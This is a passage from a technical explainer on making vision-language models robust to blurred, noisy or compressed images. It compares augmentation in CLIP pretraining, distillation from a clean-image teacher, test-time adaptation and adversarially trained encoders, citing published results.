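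A strong model can do the checking on a larger scale. It answers the question from the degraded copy, and the example stays in the training set if the answer is correct. The model should answer more than once, because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess. If it must get a four-option question right three times, with the options in a new order each time, random guessing passes only once in 64. The model should also try the question without any image, because if it can answer from the question alone, a correct answer doesn't show that the image is still readable. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Qwen3-VL-4B got about 40 percent of MMBench questions right with no image. On the harder MMMU-Pro, it scored 24.1 percent with the most strongly upsampled images and 24.4 percent with none.

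The judge must be stronger than the model being trained. A model that filters its own data keeps the questions it can already answer and discards those it gets wrong even though the evidence is in the image, which are the examples training most needs. Hao and colleagues ran Bagel, the model they were about to train, on every degraded copy, but they used the results to sort the examples and discarded none for being too hard. If Bagel answered correctly, the training example shows a direct answer, and if it failed, the example shows the model restoring the image before answering. They balanced the two groups at about 12,000 each, so Bagel got half of the questions in the set wrong. Some of these are difficult, and others may be impossible to answer from the degraded image.

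Hao and colleagues' later filter does not separate these. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example with access to the clean image and the correct answer, and they dropped an example if the reasoning still ended in a wrong answer after up to three new attempts. This catches errors in the written reasoning, but an example can pass even if the degraded image doesn't support the answer, because GPT-4.1 did not have to rely on that image. Running a strong model on the degraded copy alone would directly test whether it supports the answer.

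Developers can keep the examples that fail such a test by changing the answer to "The image is too blurred to tell", much as some collections of real photographs mark questions as unanswerable. The filter's accuracy then matters even more, because every readable image it wrongly rejects trains the model not to answer a question it could have answered.

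## Adding degraded images to contrastive image-text pretraining

Contrastive pretraining uses photographs with captions instead of questions with answers. A developer can degrade some of the photographs and leave their captions unchanged, so the encoder has to match a dark or noisy picture to the same words as the original. The encoder can learn to ignore the damage this way before the developer connects it to a language model.

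### The loss with degraded images

Degradation changes the contrastive loss in only one place. The image vector now comes from d(xᵢ), where d is a randomly drawn degradation that leaves some images clean:

−log [ exp(v(d(xᵢ)) · tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(v(d(xᵢ)) · tⱼ / τ) ].

Here v and t are the image and caption vectors, and τ is the temperature, a learned scale for their similarity. The table shows the similarity of the junction photograph to each of three captions in an invented batch, already divided by τ.

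| Junction photograph | "cars waiting at a red light" | "a dog on a beach" | "a bowl of soup" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| dark and noisy | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The model assigns the right caption a probability of 0.79 for the clean photograph and 0.55 for the degraded one. The correction to the true pair's similarity is proportional to 1 minus this probability, so it is about twice as large for the degraded copy (0.45 against 0.21). Training moves both copies' vectors toward the same caption vector, which brings them closer together even though the loss never compares them directly.

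The contrastive loss pushes the encoder to ignore the damage less strongly than it might seem. In this example, the encoder can get a low loss just by telling a road from a beach and a bowl of soup. The color of the traffic light matters only if the batch also contains a caption like "cars waiting at a green light", which is rare in a random batch. The loss also trains a single summary vector per image, whereas models such as LLaVA-1.5 pass the patch vectors to the language model. So an encoder could recognize a noisy street scene and still supply a poor vector for the patch that contains the light.

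### What standard recipes change

Developers routinely use augmentation, which means altering training images at random to make the data more varied. The original CLIP recipe's only augmentation was a random crop that kept a large part of the image, according to *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training* (Fini, Astolfi and colleagues, 2023).

Their own recipe adds two strongly altered copies, or views, of each image. A strong view may keep as little as 8 percent of the picture. It has an 80 percent chance of having its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue changed, a 50 percent chance of being blurred, and a 20 percent chance of being converted to greyscale. Each strong view has to match the caption, as in the loss above. SLIP, an earlier extension of CLIP, instead adds a second contrastive loss that matches altered views of the same image to each other without using the caption.

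Other recipes mostly use variations of the same augmentations. OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, offers color changes and greyscale as options. Meta's Perception Encoder (2025) uses heavier cropping, brightness and saturation changes, and horizontal flips. *Simplifying CLIP* (2024), which is designed for training on consumer hardware, crops to as little as 8 percent of the image and then applies two operations drawn at random from a standard set. Apple's MobileCLIP combines strong augmentation with vectors that larger teacher models computed in advance for the altered images.

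These recipes concentrate on the changes that multimodal models already handle best. On the reduced version of the test in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, eleven models averaged 65.0 percent on clean images, 63.9 after geometric changes and 63.2 after color changes, but only 58.0 with noise, 56.2 with compression and 55.1 with blur. Augmentation may partly explain this ranking, but the geometric and color changes may also have been milder. *SwordBench* examined CLIP itself on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions and found that only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across versions of the encoder.

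### The closest experiments

Fini and colleagues trained CLIP on 15 million image-caption pairs and measured its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model compares an image with a short phrase for each of 1,000 classes and picks the closest. The original recipe scored 32.7 percent. Strong augmentation of a single view raised the score to 35.2, and using several views per image raised it to 43.4. With three views, the encoder processes three times as many images in each pass through the data, so some of that gain may come from more training. An even stronger set of transformations scored slightly lower, at 43.2. They suspect it was too strong for captions that already describe their images loosely.

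All of these are scores on clean images, and the experiment does not isolate blur from the other changes. The nearest thing to a degradation test in their results is a comparison between two sets of small photographs with almost the same ten classes. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels and look blurred when enlarged to the encoder's input size, while STL-10 images measure 96 by 96. The accuracies below are for an encoder of medium size:

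| Recipe | STL-10 (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.5 | 66.0 |
| SLIP | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| Fini and colleagues | 95.5 | 71.3 |

SLIP is well ahead on the tiny images but slightly behind on the larger ones, and the pattern also holds with a smaller and a larger encoder. Matching two altered views to each other may therefore help more with missing detail than matching each view to a caption. The evidence is indirect, since the two datasets also differ in other ways and STL-10 scores have little room to improve.

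The largest relevant run comes from Mehta, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2022), in *RangeAugment*. They trained CLIP on 302 million pairs with random changes in brightness, contrast and Gaussian noise, and let the training process learn how strong each change should be. An additional loss term keeps the average similarity between the original and the altered image near a target, which they measure as

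PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared pixel change)

for pixel values between 0 and 1. The target fell from 40 to 20 during training, so the typical pixel change grew from 0.01 to 0.1. If noise alone accounted for the change, 0.1 would equal the "high" setting for Gaussian noise in *VLM-RobustBench*. But brightness and contrast contribute to it too, and Mehta and colleagues describe the amount of augmentation that CLIP learned as small.

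Mehta and colleagues' model reached 68.3 percent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, the same as the original CLIP, while OpenCLIP's model scored 67.1. Both of the earlier models were trained on 400 million pairs. The comparison is not controlled, because the datasets differ and Mehta and colleagues also varied the image size during training. It shows that a model trained with mild noise can still be accurate on clean images at this scale, but they did not test the model on corrupted images. In their experiments with an image classifier, a wide range of noise slightly lowered accuracy on clean images, whereas wide ranges of contrast and brightness raised it by 1.0 and 0.7 points.

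There appears to be no published large-scale comparison of image-text pretraining with and without added noise, blur or compression that reports accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. A small controlled comparison would need only modest compute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained encoders from scratch on 10 million images in three days with four A100 graphics processors. Two such runs, identical except that one adds degraded images, would provide this comparison at that scale.

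### Whether the training data matter more

An alternative explanation for CLIP's robustness leaves augmentation out entirely. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, attributed it almost exclusively to the variety of images in the training data. They used a measure called effective robustness, which corrects for the tendency of accurate models to do better on every test. They fit a curve β that predicts a standard classifier's accuracy on a harder test from its accuracy on ImageNet. For a new model f,

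effective robustness = accuracy on the harder test − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

Standard classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP models lose about 6. If both start at 75 percent on ImageNet, CLIP's effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points.

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. To test captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels of the same images. The model trained on captions was no more robust. They then trained a model without captions on 15 million Flickr images and tuned it on labels found by simple word matching. It performed about as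 well as CLIP trained on the same images. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged, which rules out size alone as the cause.

The conclusion covers only natural shifts, such as new photographs, sketches, artworks and objects seen from unusual angles. Fang and colleagues distinguish these from synthetic changes such as Gaussian noise and blur, which they leave out. Liu and colleagues did not test on corrupted images either. They trained CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from images without captions, on the same 10 million images, and the two reached 53.0 and 53.5 percent on ImageNetV2.

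The evidence that training data affects robustness is weaker for corruptions, and other factors matter too. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, tested CLIP models on motion blur, focus errors and other corruptions that account for scene depth. Convolutional encoders, which process an image with small sliding filters, were more robust than transformers, which compare all patches with one another. Better filtering of the training data also made the transformers more robust.

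Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, compared three models on corruptions that a language model had chosen to suit settings such as driving, factory inspection and medical imaging. CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, was the most robust overall, and ALIGN, trained on over a billion, was the least, so a larger dataset does not guarantee robustness to corruption. ALIGN's image encoder, unlike CLIP's, is convolutional, but the type of encoder does not predict the ranking either. Developers of such models often disclose little about their augmentation, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the data.

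The clearest evidence that both pretraining data and augmentation matter comes from ordinary image classifiers. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), pretraining on a larger labelled dataset and training with varied augmentation both reduced errors on ImageNet-C and on real blurry photographs. Across four types of synthetic blur, a classifier with extra pretraining misclassified 59 percent of images on average, compared with 62 percent for one trained with added noise. On the real photographs, the error rates were 54.8 and 56.9 percent. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, more pretraining data helped, but augmentation usually made little difference. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding for natural shifts, but it doesn't show that the finding holds for corruptions.

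Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that augmentation helps classifiers most on corruptions that resemble the augmentations used in training. Several popular methods did much worse on corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

Image-text data collected from the web already include dark, blurred and heavily compressed photographs. If only 1 percent of CLIP's 400 million training images were visibly degraded, that would still be 4 million captioned examples. Synthetic degradation is most likely to help with types or severities that are rare in web data, and it may add little for ordinary JPEG compression.

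### Costs for captions, detail and compute

A caption can describe something that the degraded image no longer shows. If the junction photograph turns grey, the encoder has to match a picture without color to the words "red light", and at best it can guess from context, as with the invalid question-answer pairs described earlier. Fini and colleagues' hue changes can shift a color by up to a tenth of the color wheel, enough to turn red into orange. For this reason, *RePercENT* (2026), which trains on images paired with figurative language, uses blur, noise and flips but avoids changes in hue and saturation.

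Captions that mention sharpness, brightness or weather raise the same problem for blur, darkness and fog. A developer could add "blurry" to the caption of a blurred image, but then the encoder would learn to represent the blur instead of ignoring it. That might be useful if the finished model should tell users when an image is unreadable.

Fini and colleagues reduce the mismatch in three ways. One lightly cropped view of each image keeps its original colors, so the red light still looks red when paired with the word "red". The light and strong views pass through separate final layers before being compared with the captions. The layers for strong views can discard color while the encoder keeps it, which helps a multimodal model because it uses only the encoder. The researchers also apply label smoothing to strong views, so the model is not trained to be completely certain of the right caption.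 Raising the smoothing from 0 to 0.1 added 2.8 points of accuracy.

Strong augmentation can still make a model worse at fine distinctions. With the medium-sized encoder, accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land use, fell from 30.2 percent under the original recipe to 12.6 percent under the new one, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. The drop may be partly due to chance, because the new recipe reached 23.2 percent after seven more passes through the data.

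The effect on reading text is even less clear. One of their tests asks whether a sentence drawn as an image is positive or negative, and every model scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Mirroring is a risk because it turns text backward, and a crop to 8 percent of an image can remove the words. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that captions matter for reading text. When they connected their two encoders to the same language model, the version with CLIP averaged 47.5 percent on two text-reading tests and the version with DINO averaged 40.0. They did not vary the degradation, but the gap is a reason to test text reading separately whenever augmentation weakens the link between image and caption.

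Training takes more compute if degraded images are added to the clean ones than if they replace them. Replacement adds almost nothing beyond the image processing, which lengthened training by 0.5 to 3 percent in Mehta and colleagues' classifier experiments, although older augmentation methods added about 25 percent. Each added view requires another pass through the image encoder. Liu and colleagues put the original CLIP training at about 73,000 hours on a V100 graphics processor, so each extra full-size view could add nearly as much again. Fini and colleagues cut training time by 10 to 20 percent with smaller views of 160 to 192 pixels, but accuracy fell sharply below 128 pixels.

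Training a finished encoder to reproduce its own clean-image output avoids most of this cost, as well as the dependence on captions.

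## Training an existing image encoder to reproduce its clean-image output

In this method, called distillation, one network learns from another's output. The training target is the original encoder's vector for the clean image, so developers need only unlabelled clean images and software to degrade them.

### How clean-teacher distillation works

1. The developer makes two copies of a finished encoder. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen. The other, the student, starts with the same weights.
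2. The teacher turns a clean photograph x, such as the road junction, into a vector R(x).
3. Software degrades the same photograph, with the same crop, and the student turns the degraded copy d(x) into a vector S(d(x)).
4. A loss measures how far apart the two vectors are, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.
5. At the end, the developer discards the teacher and uses the student in its place.

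The simplest loss is the squared distance. For vectors of length 1,

‖S(d(x)) − R(x)‖² = 2 − 2 · S(d(x)) · R(x),

so reducing the distance is the same as raising the similarity. A caption may leave out the traffic light, but the teacher's vector contains whatever the encoder registers in the clean photograph. The student also inherits the teacher's weaknesses, because anything the teacher misses is missing from the target.

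If the student's output for a degraded image exactly matched the teacher's output for the clean one, the projector and the language model would receive the same input as before and could stay unchanged. An exact match is possible only when the degraded image still determines the teacher's vector. If a junction with a red light and one with a green light turn into the same dark blur, the student has to give both the same vector, and the vector that minimizes the squared distance lies between the two targets. This is less harmful than training a model to answer "red" without evidence, although the language model may still name a definite color when given the in-between vector.

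### The original experiments with CLIP

The method goes back to Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*. Their loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the clean-image vectors of the whole batch in place of the captions:

−log [ exp(S(d(xᵢ)) · R(xᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(S(d(xᵢ)) · R(xⱼ) / τ) ].

Suppose the student's vector for the degraded junction has a similarity of 0.8 with the junction's clean vector, 0.7 with that of another street and 0.1 with that of a dog. With their temperature of 0.1, the loss is 0.31, and training pushes the student's vector away from the other street's almost entirely, and hardly at all from the dog's. The squared distance doesn't push it away from other images, and it gave the lowest accuracy of the losses they compared in a test on images with 90 to 99 percent of the pixels missing.

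They trained students from a convolutional CLIP encoder on about 127,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, without using the labels. Each student was trained for one degradation at one strength. To evaluate a student, they froze it and trained a linear classifier, a single layer that assigns a class to each of the student's output vectors.

The table gives accuracy in percent on degraded images. The classifier for the original CLIP encoder was trained on degraded images. The student appears twice, first with a classifier trained on the teacher's vectors for clean images, then with one trained on the student's own vectors for degraded images. The last column is a conventional classifier pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on labelled degraded images.

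| Degradation | Original CLIP | Student, clean-trained classifier | Student, retrained classifier | Conventional classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pixels missing | 41.3 | 80.1 | 85.9 | 77.5 |
| 75% of pixels missing | 24.0 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 75.7 |
| 90% of pixels missing | 14.5 | 78.1 | 83.0 | 74.1 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 75.2 | 77.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 25.1 | 75.7 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
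| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 7.7 | 70.5 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 22.3 | 73.1 | 77.8 | 68.9 |

The clean-trained classifier is the closest test here to placing a student in a finished multimodal model, because the classifier had never received the student's output. It worked even under noise that made the original encoder nearly useless. Retraining it added 5 to 8 points, so the student's vectors were close to the teacher's but did not match them. The clean-trained classifier did better with 90 percent of the pixels missing than with 75 percent, which suggests that chance shifts these scores by a point or two.

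Most of these degradations are far stronger than those in the usual benchmarks. At σ = 0.1, the "high" noise setting in *VLM-RobustBench*, the student with the clean-trained classifier scored only 2 points higher than the original encoder.

The gains did not carry over well to other kinds of damage. Ravula and colleagues trained a further student on random mixtures of blur and noise and tested it on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. It beat a conventional classifier, tuned only on clean images, on six: the four kinds of noise, glass blur and pixelation. It scored 61.1 percent on JPEG compression, against the classifier's 77.8, and 44.4 percent on motion blur, against 59.4. The two networks differ in their original training, and the comparison leaves out the original CLIP encoder, so it doesn't show whether distillation made CLIP worse on these corruptions. But it gives no reason to expect a student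 trained on blur and noise to handle compression.

### A version for vision transformers

Most current multimodal models use transformer encoders and pass on patch vectors, whereas Ravula and colleagues matched only one summary vector per image. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, match three things. They start from a medium-sized transformer trained with DINO, and their loss is

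L = L(summary) + L(patch) + 50 · L(attention).

The first term is the squared distance between the teacher's and the student's summary vectors. The second is the average squared distance between their patch vectors at the same position. The third compares how strongly each model's summary vector draws on each patch in the last layer, separately for each attention head. The third term is multiplied by 50 because its values are much smaller than those of the other two.

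Alexis and colleagues also train on 100 ImageNet classes, with a separate student for each setting: 75 or 90 percent of the pixels missing, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or 0.5, and two strengths of blur. They then tune each student on labelled images with the same degradation. Distillation raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.9 points over the same DINO encoder tuned on those labels without it. Under the stronger blur, accuracy was 83.9 percent with distillation and 80.1 percent without it.

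The advantage was often larger on other datasets. With strong noise, accuracy on the small photographs of STL-10 rose from 80.0 to 92.1 percent. With strong blur, accuracy on CAMELYON17, where the task is to recognize tumors in microscope images of tissue, rose from 59.7 to 74.8 percent. On aerial photographs, the gain under blur was only 1.4 points.

Matching patches and attention added just 0.4 to 0.7 points over matching the summary vector alone. But classification is a weak test of these terms because recognizing the main object rarely depends on a single patch. Reading a sign or finding a distant traffic light does, so the patch term may matter more in a multimodal model.

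Alexis and colleagues report no scores on clean images, so any loss of performance on them is unknown. They also tuned every student on labels before testing it, so they did not test whether a student works with components built for its teacher. They acknowledge that a user needs to know which degradation an image has before choosing the right encoder.

### Why degraded images hurt CLIP

CLIP loses most of its accuracy at severity 5, the highest level in ImageNet-C. *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured 67.7 percent accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 24.5 percent at severity 5 for a medium-sized version of CLIP. *SwordBench* reports milder results, but it leaves out that level. *Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) found a similar fall in an OpenCLIP model, from 67.0 to 23.1 percent. Naming the corruption in the text prompt did not help (22.7 percent),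 so the problem lies mainly in the image vectors.

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, examined how these vectors change. Their main measure is the between-class variance,

V = (1/C) Σ_c ‖z̄_c − z̄‖²,

where C is the number of classes, z̄_c the average vector of class c and z̄ the average over all images. V fell steadily as severity rose, and so did the variance within each class, which means that the vectors of all images moved closer together. Across 76 conditions on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, the correlation between V and accuracy was 0.98. On corrupted ImageNet images it was 0.93.

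They explain the shrinkage with a simplified model of two classes. An image's features have four parts: those that identify the class, with squared length m; unrelated ones such as the background, b; a shift that the degradation adds equally to every image, D; and random noise, r. The last two grow with the severity s. CLIP then scales the vector to length 1, which gives

V = m / (m + b + s²(D + r)).

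With invented values of m = b = 4, D = 6 and r = 2, V falls from 0.5 on clean images to 0.25 at s = 1. The class features are as strong as before, but they make up a smaller part of a fixed-length vector because some of that length represents fog in every foggy photograph. Distillation works against this drop in V because its targets, the vectors of clean images, are still well separated.

### Repairing the encoder during use

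Test-time adaptation adjusts a model on the unlabelled images it receives in use. Mint, a method by Bao and colleagues, takes a small batch of images and uses CLIP's predictions as provisional labels. It then changes only the scaling parameters of the encoder's normalization layers to increase the variance between the provisional classes. Because Mint keeps running averages over earlier batches, it can do this even with one image at a time. It also moves each class's text vector toward that class's average image vector.

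Mint raised the accuracy of a large CLIP model on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 39.6 to 47.0 percent. Without Mint, the model scores 73.0 percent on clean images, so Mint recovered 7.4 of the 33.4 points lost to corruption. Part of that gain is general improvement, since accuracy on clean images also rose, to 75.6 percent. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy shrank by 4.8 points. When all 15 corruption types were mixed together, as they might be in practice, accuracy was 45.2 percent. Mint takes about three times as long as plain CLIP, 67 seconds instead of 21 for 10,000 small images.

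The larger obstacle for multimodal models is that Mint needs a fixed list of classes to sort images into, and an open question about a photograph has no such list. *BATCLIP* also relies on class predictions, and it adjusts CLIP's text encoder, which models such as LLaVA-1.5 do not use.

### Training on denoised and then noisy images

Distillation assumes that clean images exist. In fields such as medical imaging and astronomy, developers may have only noisy ones. The usual solution is to train a denoiser, a restoration model for noise, and run every image through it. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ditch the Denoiser*, use one only during training:

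1. They train a denoiser on the noisy images alone. It learns by comparing two smaller images sampled from neighboring pixels of the same noisy picture.
2. They denoise the whole dataset and train an encoder on the result from scratch, using DINOv2, a successor of DINO.
3. They restart the training on the original noisy images, beginning with the weights from step 2.
4. In the stronger version, a frozen copy of the denoised-stage encoder serves as a teacher. It receives the denoised version of each image while the student receives the noisy one, and an extra loss keeps their outputs close.

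After that, the encoder takes noisy images directly. Lu and colleagues compared it with a pipeline that keeps the denoiser in front of an encoder trained on denoised images. The figures are the percentage accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, tested on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The two noise levels are about σ = 0.4 and σ = 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Noisy images, σ = 0.4 | Clean images | Noisy images, σ = 1 | Clean images |
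|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser pipeline | 73.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| Denoised, then noisy, with teacher | 72.1 | 75.2 | 55.8 | 65.6 |
| Denoised, then noisy | 70.9 | 74.3 | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| Noisy only | 70.7 | 74.1 | 51.0 | 61.6 |

The encoder with a teacher scores 1.0 to 1.4 points below the pipeline on noisy images but doesn't need the extra network. Another table in the same paper lists its scores as 71.5 and 54.9, which would make the gap 1.6 to 2.3 points. On clean images, where the pipeline's encoder ran without its denoiser, the ranking depends on the noise level used in training. An encoder trained only on clean images scores 79.0 on them, at least 3 points more than any of the four versions.

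The benefit of starting with denoised images shrinks as training gets longer. On a 100-class subset with noise of σ = 0.4, it was 12.7 points after 200 passes through the data and 2.0 after 1,000. All of these experiments use synthetic noise, and the method depends on a reasonably good denoiser.

A developer who already has a good encoder and clean images can skip the denoiser, which turns step 4 into clean-teacher distillation. In the denoiser-based method, a frozen teacher from a different training run gave no useful guidance, even when it had learned from the same denoised images, because its outputs were not aligned with the student's. This is a good reason to start teacher and student from the same weights here too.

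### What to check before using the new encoder

None of these experiments placed the distilled encoder in a multimodal model, so a developer has to test whether the gains survive there.

The student can drift away from the teacher on clean images, especially if its training contains none. In the mixture that Ravula and colleagues used, only about 4 percent of the images had neither blur nor noise. That student scored 72.6 percent on ImageNet-C's brightness changes, which are among the mildest corruptions, while the conventional classifier scored 86.0. But drift isn't inevitable, since a student trained on noise between σ = 0.1 and 0.3 still reached 85.7 percent at σ = 0.02. A simple measure of drift is the average of 1 − S(x) · R(x) over clean images, which is zero before training starts. Training the student on some clean images, with the teacher's output as the target, counteracts the drift.

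*LR0.FM* (2025) adapts an encoder to low-resolution images by freezing all of its weights and training only a set of added tokens. Removing the tokens restores the original encoder.

Fine detail needs its own test, because an average over patches can hide a local failure. If the traffic light fills one of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, that patch has less than 0.2 percent of the weight in the patch loss. The student could reproduce the road and sky almost perfectly and still get the light wrong. Tests of text reading and small objects are more likely to reveal this than classification tests. The risk grows if the student is also smaller than the teacher. *UltraViT* (2026), which compresses encoders for use on phones, warns that shrinking the teacher's feature grid to fit the student loses fine spatial information.

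Finally, the student must still work with the old projector, which learned from the original encoder's outputs. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, the projector converts each patch vector separately, so it can't use neighboring patches to correct an error in one of them. The distillation loss should therefore cover the vectors that the projector takes as input. In LLaVA-1.5 these come from the encoder's second-to-last layer, whereas Alexis and colleagues match the last layer.

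A developer can swap only the student encoder into the multimodal model and compare its scores on clean images with the original model's. If the scores fall, the developer can retrain the projector while keeping the encoder and language model frozen. If the scores then recover, the student had kept the information in a form the old projector could not use. If they stay low, the student has probably lost information that the teacher kept, and the better remedy is to distill with more clean images or a stronger patch loss. The same checks apply to FARE, the adversarial counterpart of this method, which replaces the degraded images with ones altered to mislead the encoder.

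## Replacing the image encoder or combining several

Instead of retraining an encoder, a developer can replace it or run several side by side. Encoders designed to resist attacks change their output little when someone manipulates the pixels. In tests so far, they have helped little with ordinary image degradation, and switching to them usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

### How adversarial training changes an encoder

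TeCoA, an early method, starts from a finished CLIP encoder φ and the labelled photographs of ImageNet. For a photograph x of class y, it searches for the altered copy z with the largest classification loss, then updates the encoder to reduce that loss:

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), tₖ)) ].

Here tₖ is CLIP's text vector for "A photo of" followed by the name of class k. The condition on z ensures no pixel value changes by more than ε. The search takes ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

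Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses. The loss involves only ImageNet's class names, so the encoder can get worse at everything else. The cosine also ignores the length of the vector, so training can change the length arbitrarily, and models such as LLaVA use the vector at its full length. Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text:

L(x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖².

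FARE is clean-teacher distillation that uses the worst possible copy of each image instead of a randomly degraded one. The search for that copy can also pick the unaltered image, so a small loss guarantees little drift on clean images too. FARE takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2 percent of the compute used to train CLIP originally.

Simple arithmetic suggests that an encoder trained to withstand adversarial attacks should also withstand random noise. Suppose a network adds up n pixel values with equal weight. An attack that moves every value by ε shifts the sum by nε, while random noise shifts it by only about √n·σ. For the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color image, an attack with the usual ε of 4/255 shifts the sum by about 2,360, and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 shifts it by about 39. But a real encoder is far from a simple sum, and noise of σ = 0.1 typically moves a pixel six times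 as far as the attacks used in training.

### The cost on clean images

Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and left the rest of the model unchanged. COCO tests photo captioning (scored by CIDEr), VQAv2 tests answers to general questions about images, and TextVQA tests answers to questions about text in photographs.

| Encoder | COCO | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
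| CLIP | 115.5 | 74.5 | 37.1 |
| FARE, ε = 2/255 | 109.9 | 71.7 | 31.9 |
| FARE, ε = 4/255 | 102.4 | 68.3 | 27.6 |
| TeCoA, ε = 2/255 | 98.4 | 66.9 | 24.1 |
| TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 88.3 | 63.2 | 20.7 |

Performance drops most on tasks that require reading text. With the stronger version of FARE, LLaVA loses 8 percent of its VQAv2 score but 26 percent of its TextVQA score.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, tried much larger encoders than CLIP's, with 632 million and 1 billion parameters compared with 304 million. These encoders had gone through adversarial training on web-scale data and then on ImageNet. The researchers trained LLaVA's projector and language model on top of them, so that both could adapt to the encoders' output vectors. With the billion-parameter encoder, LLaVA still scored lower than with CLIP, at 110.4 versus 126.5 on COCO and 24.3 versus 44.1 on TextVQA.

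The ImageNet stage seems to cause much of this loss. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a 2026 follow-up by an overlapping team, includes encoders trained without it. The 632-million-parameter encoder scored 21.0 on TextVQA with the ImageNet stage and 42.3 without it, close to CLIP's 42.9 in the same study. Without that stage, it scored 122.7 on COCO, slightly above CLIP's 121.3. Training on labels for 1,000 kinds of object doesn't require an encoder to preserve the shapes of letters, which would explain this result. Developers can now get an attack-resistant encoder with almost no loss in performance on clean images.

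### Results on ordinary corruption

Malik and colleagues also ran the models on the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C. For each type, they report the relative drop from the mildest to the strongest level, 100 · (S₁ − S₅) / S₁. The table averages these drops over all 15 types, and lower is better. Sim-CLIP is another adversarially tuned version of CLIP. OKVQA is a set of questions that require outside knowledge.

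| Encoder | COCO | VQAv2 | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.3 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| FARE | 51.6 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
| Sim-CLIP | 49.0 | 17.5 | 18.7 |
| Large robust encoder, 632 million | 35.7 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Large robust encoder, 1 billion | 34.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 |

Ordinary CLIP has the smallest average drop on all three tasks. The large encoders clearly beat FARE and Sim-CLIP, the comparison Malik and colleagues emphasize, but beat CLIP only on some types of damage. On captions, CLIP has the smallest drop for 9 of the 15 types. The billion-parameter encoder does better than CLIP on JPEG compression (a drop of 2.2 percent against 10.7), glass blur (48.6 against 58.9), elastic distortion, Gaussian noise and impulse noise.

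Its worst results come from fog and low contrast. At the strongest loss of contrast, its caption score falls by 95.7 percent, while CLIP's falls by 31.2. Adversarial training may be responsible. An attacker who can change each pixel by 4/255 can create or erase a brightness difference of about 0.03, so the encoder learns to ignore differences that small. Reducing the contrast to 5 percent shrinks the difference between a red lamp and its housing from 0.6 to 0.03, so the encoder would ignore the lamp too. When contrast is excluded from the averages, the 632-million-parameter encoder has slightly smaller drops than CLIP, 12.3 against 12.6 on VQAv2 and 11.5 against 12.3 on OKVQA.

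These drops do not reflect the robust encoders' lower starting scores. Malik and colleagues do not list the scores at the mildest level, but applying the drops to the clean scores gives an estimate, which is rough because even mild corruption lowers scores. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, CLIP would fall from 126.5 to about 84 and the billion-parameter encoder from 110.4 to about 80. CLIP would also stay ahead on JPEG compression, 113 to 108. Of the five corruption types where the robust encoder has the smaller drop, it would overtake CLIP only on glass blur, 57 to 52.

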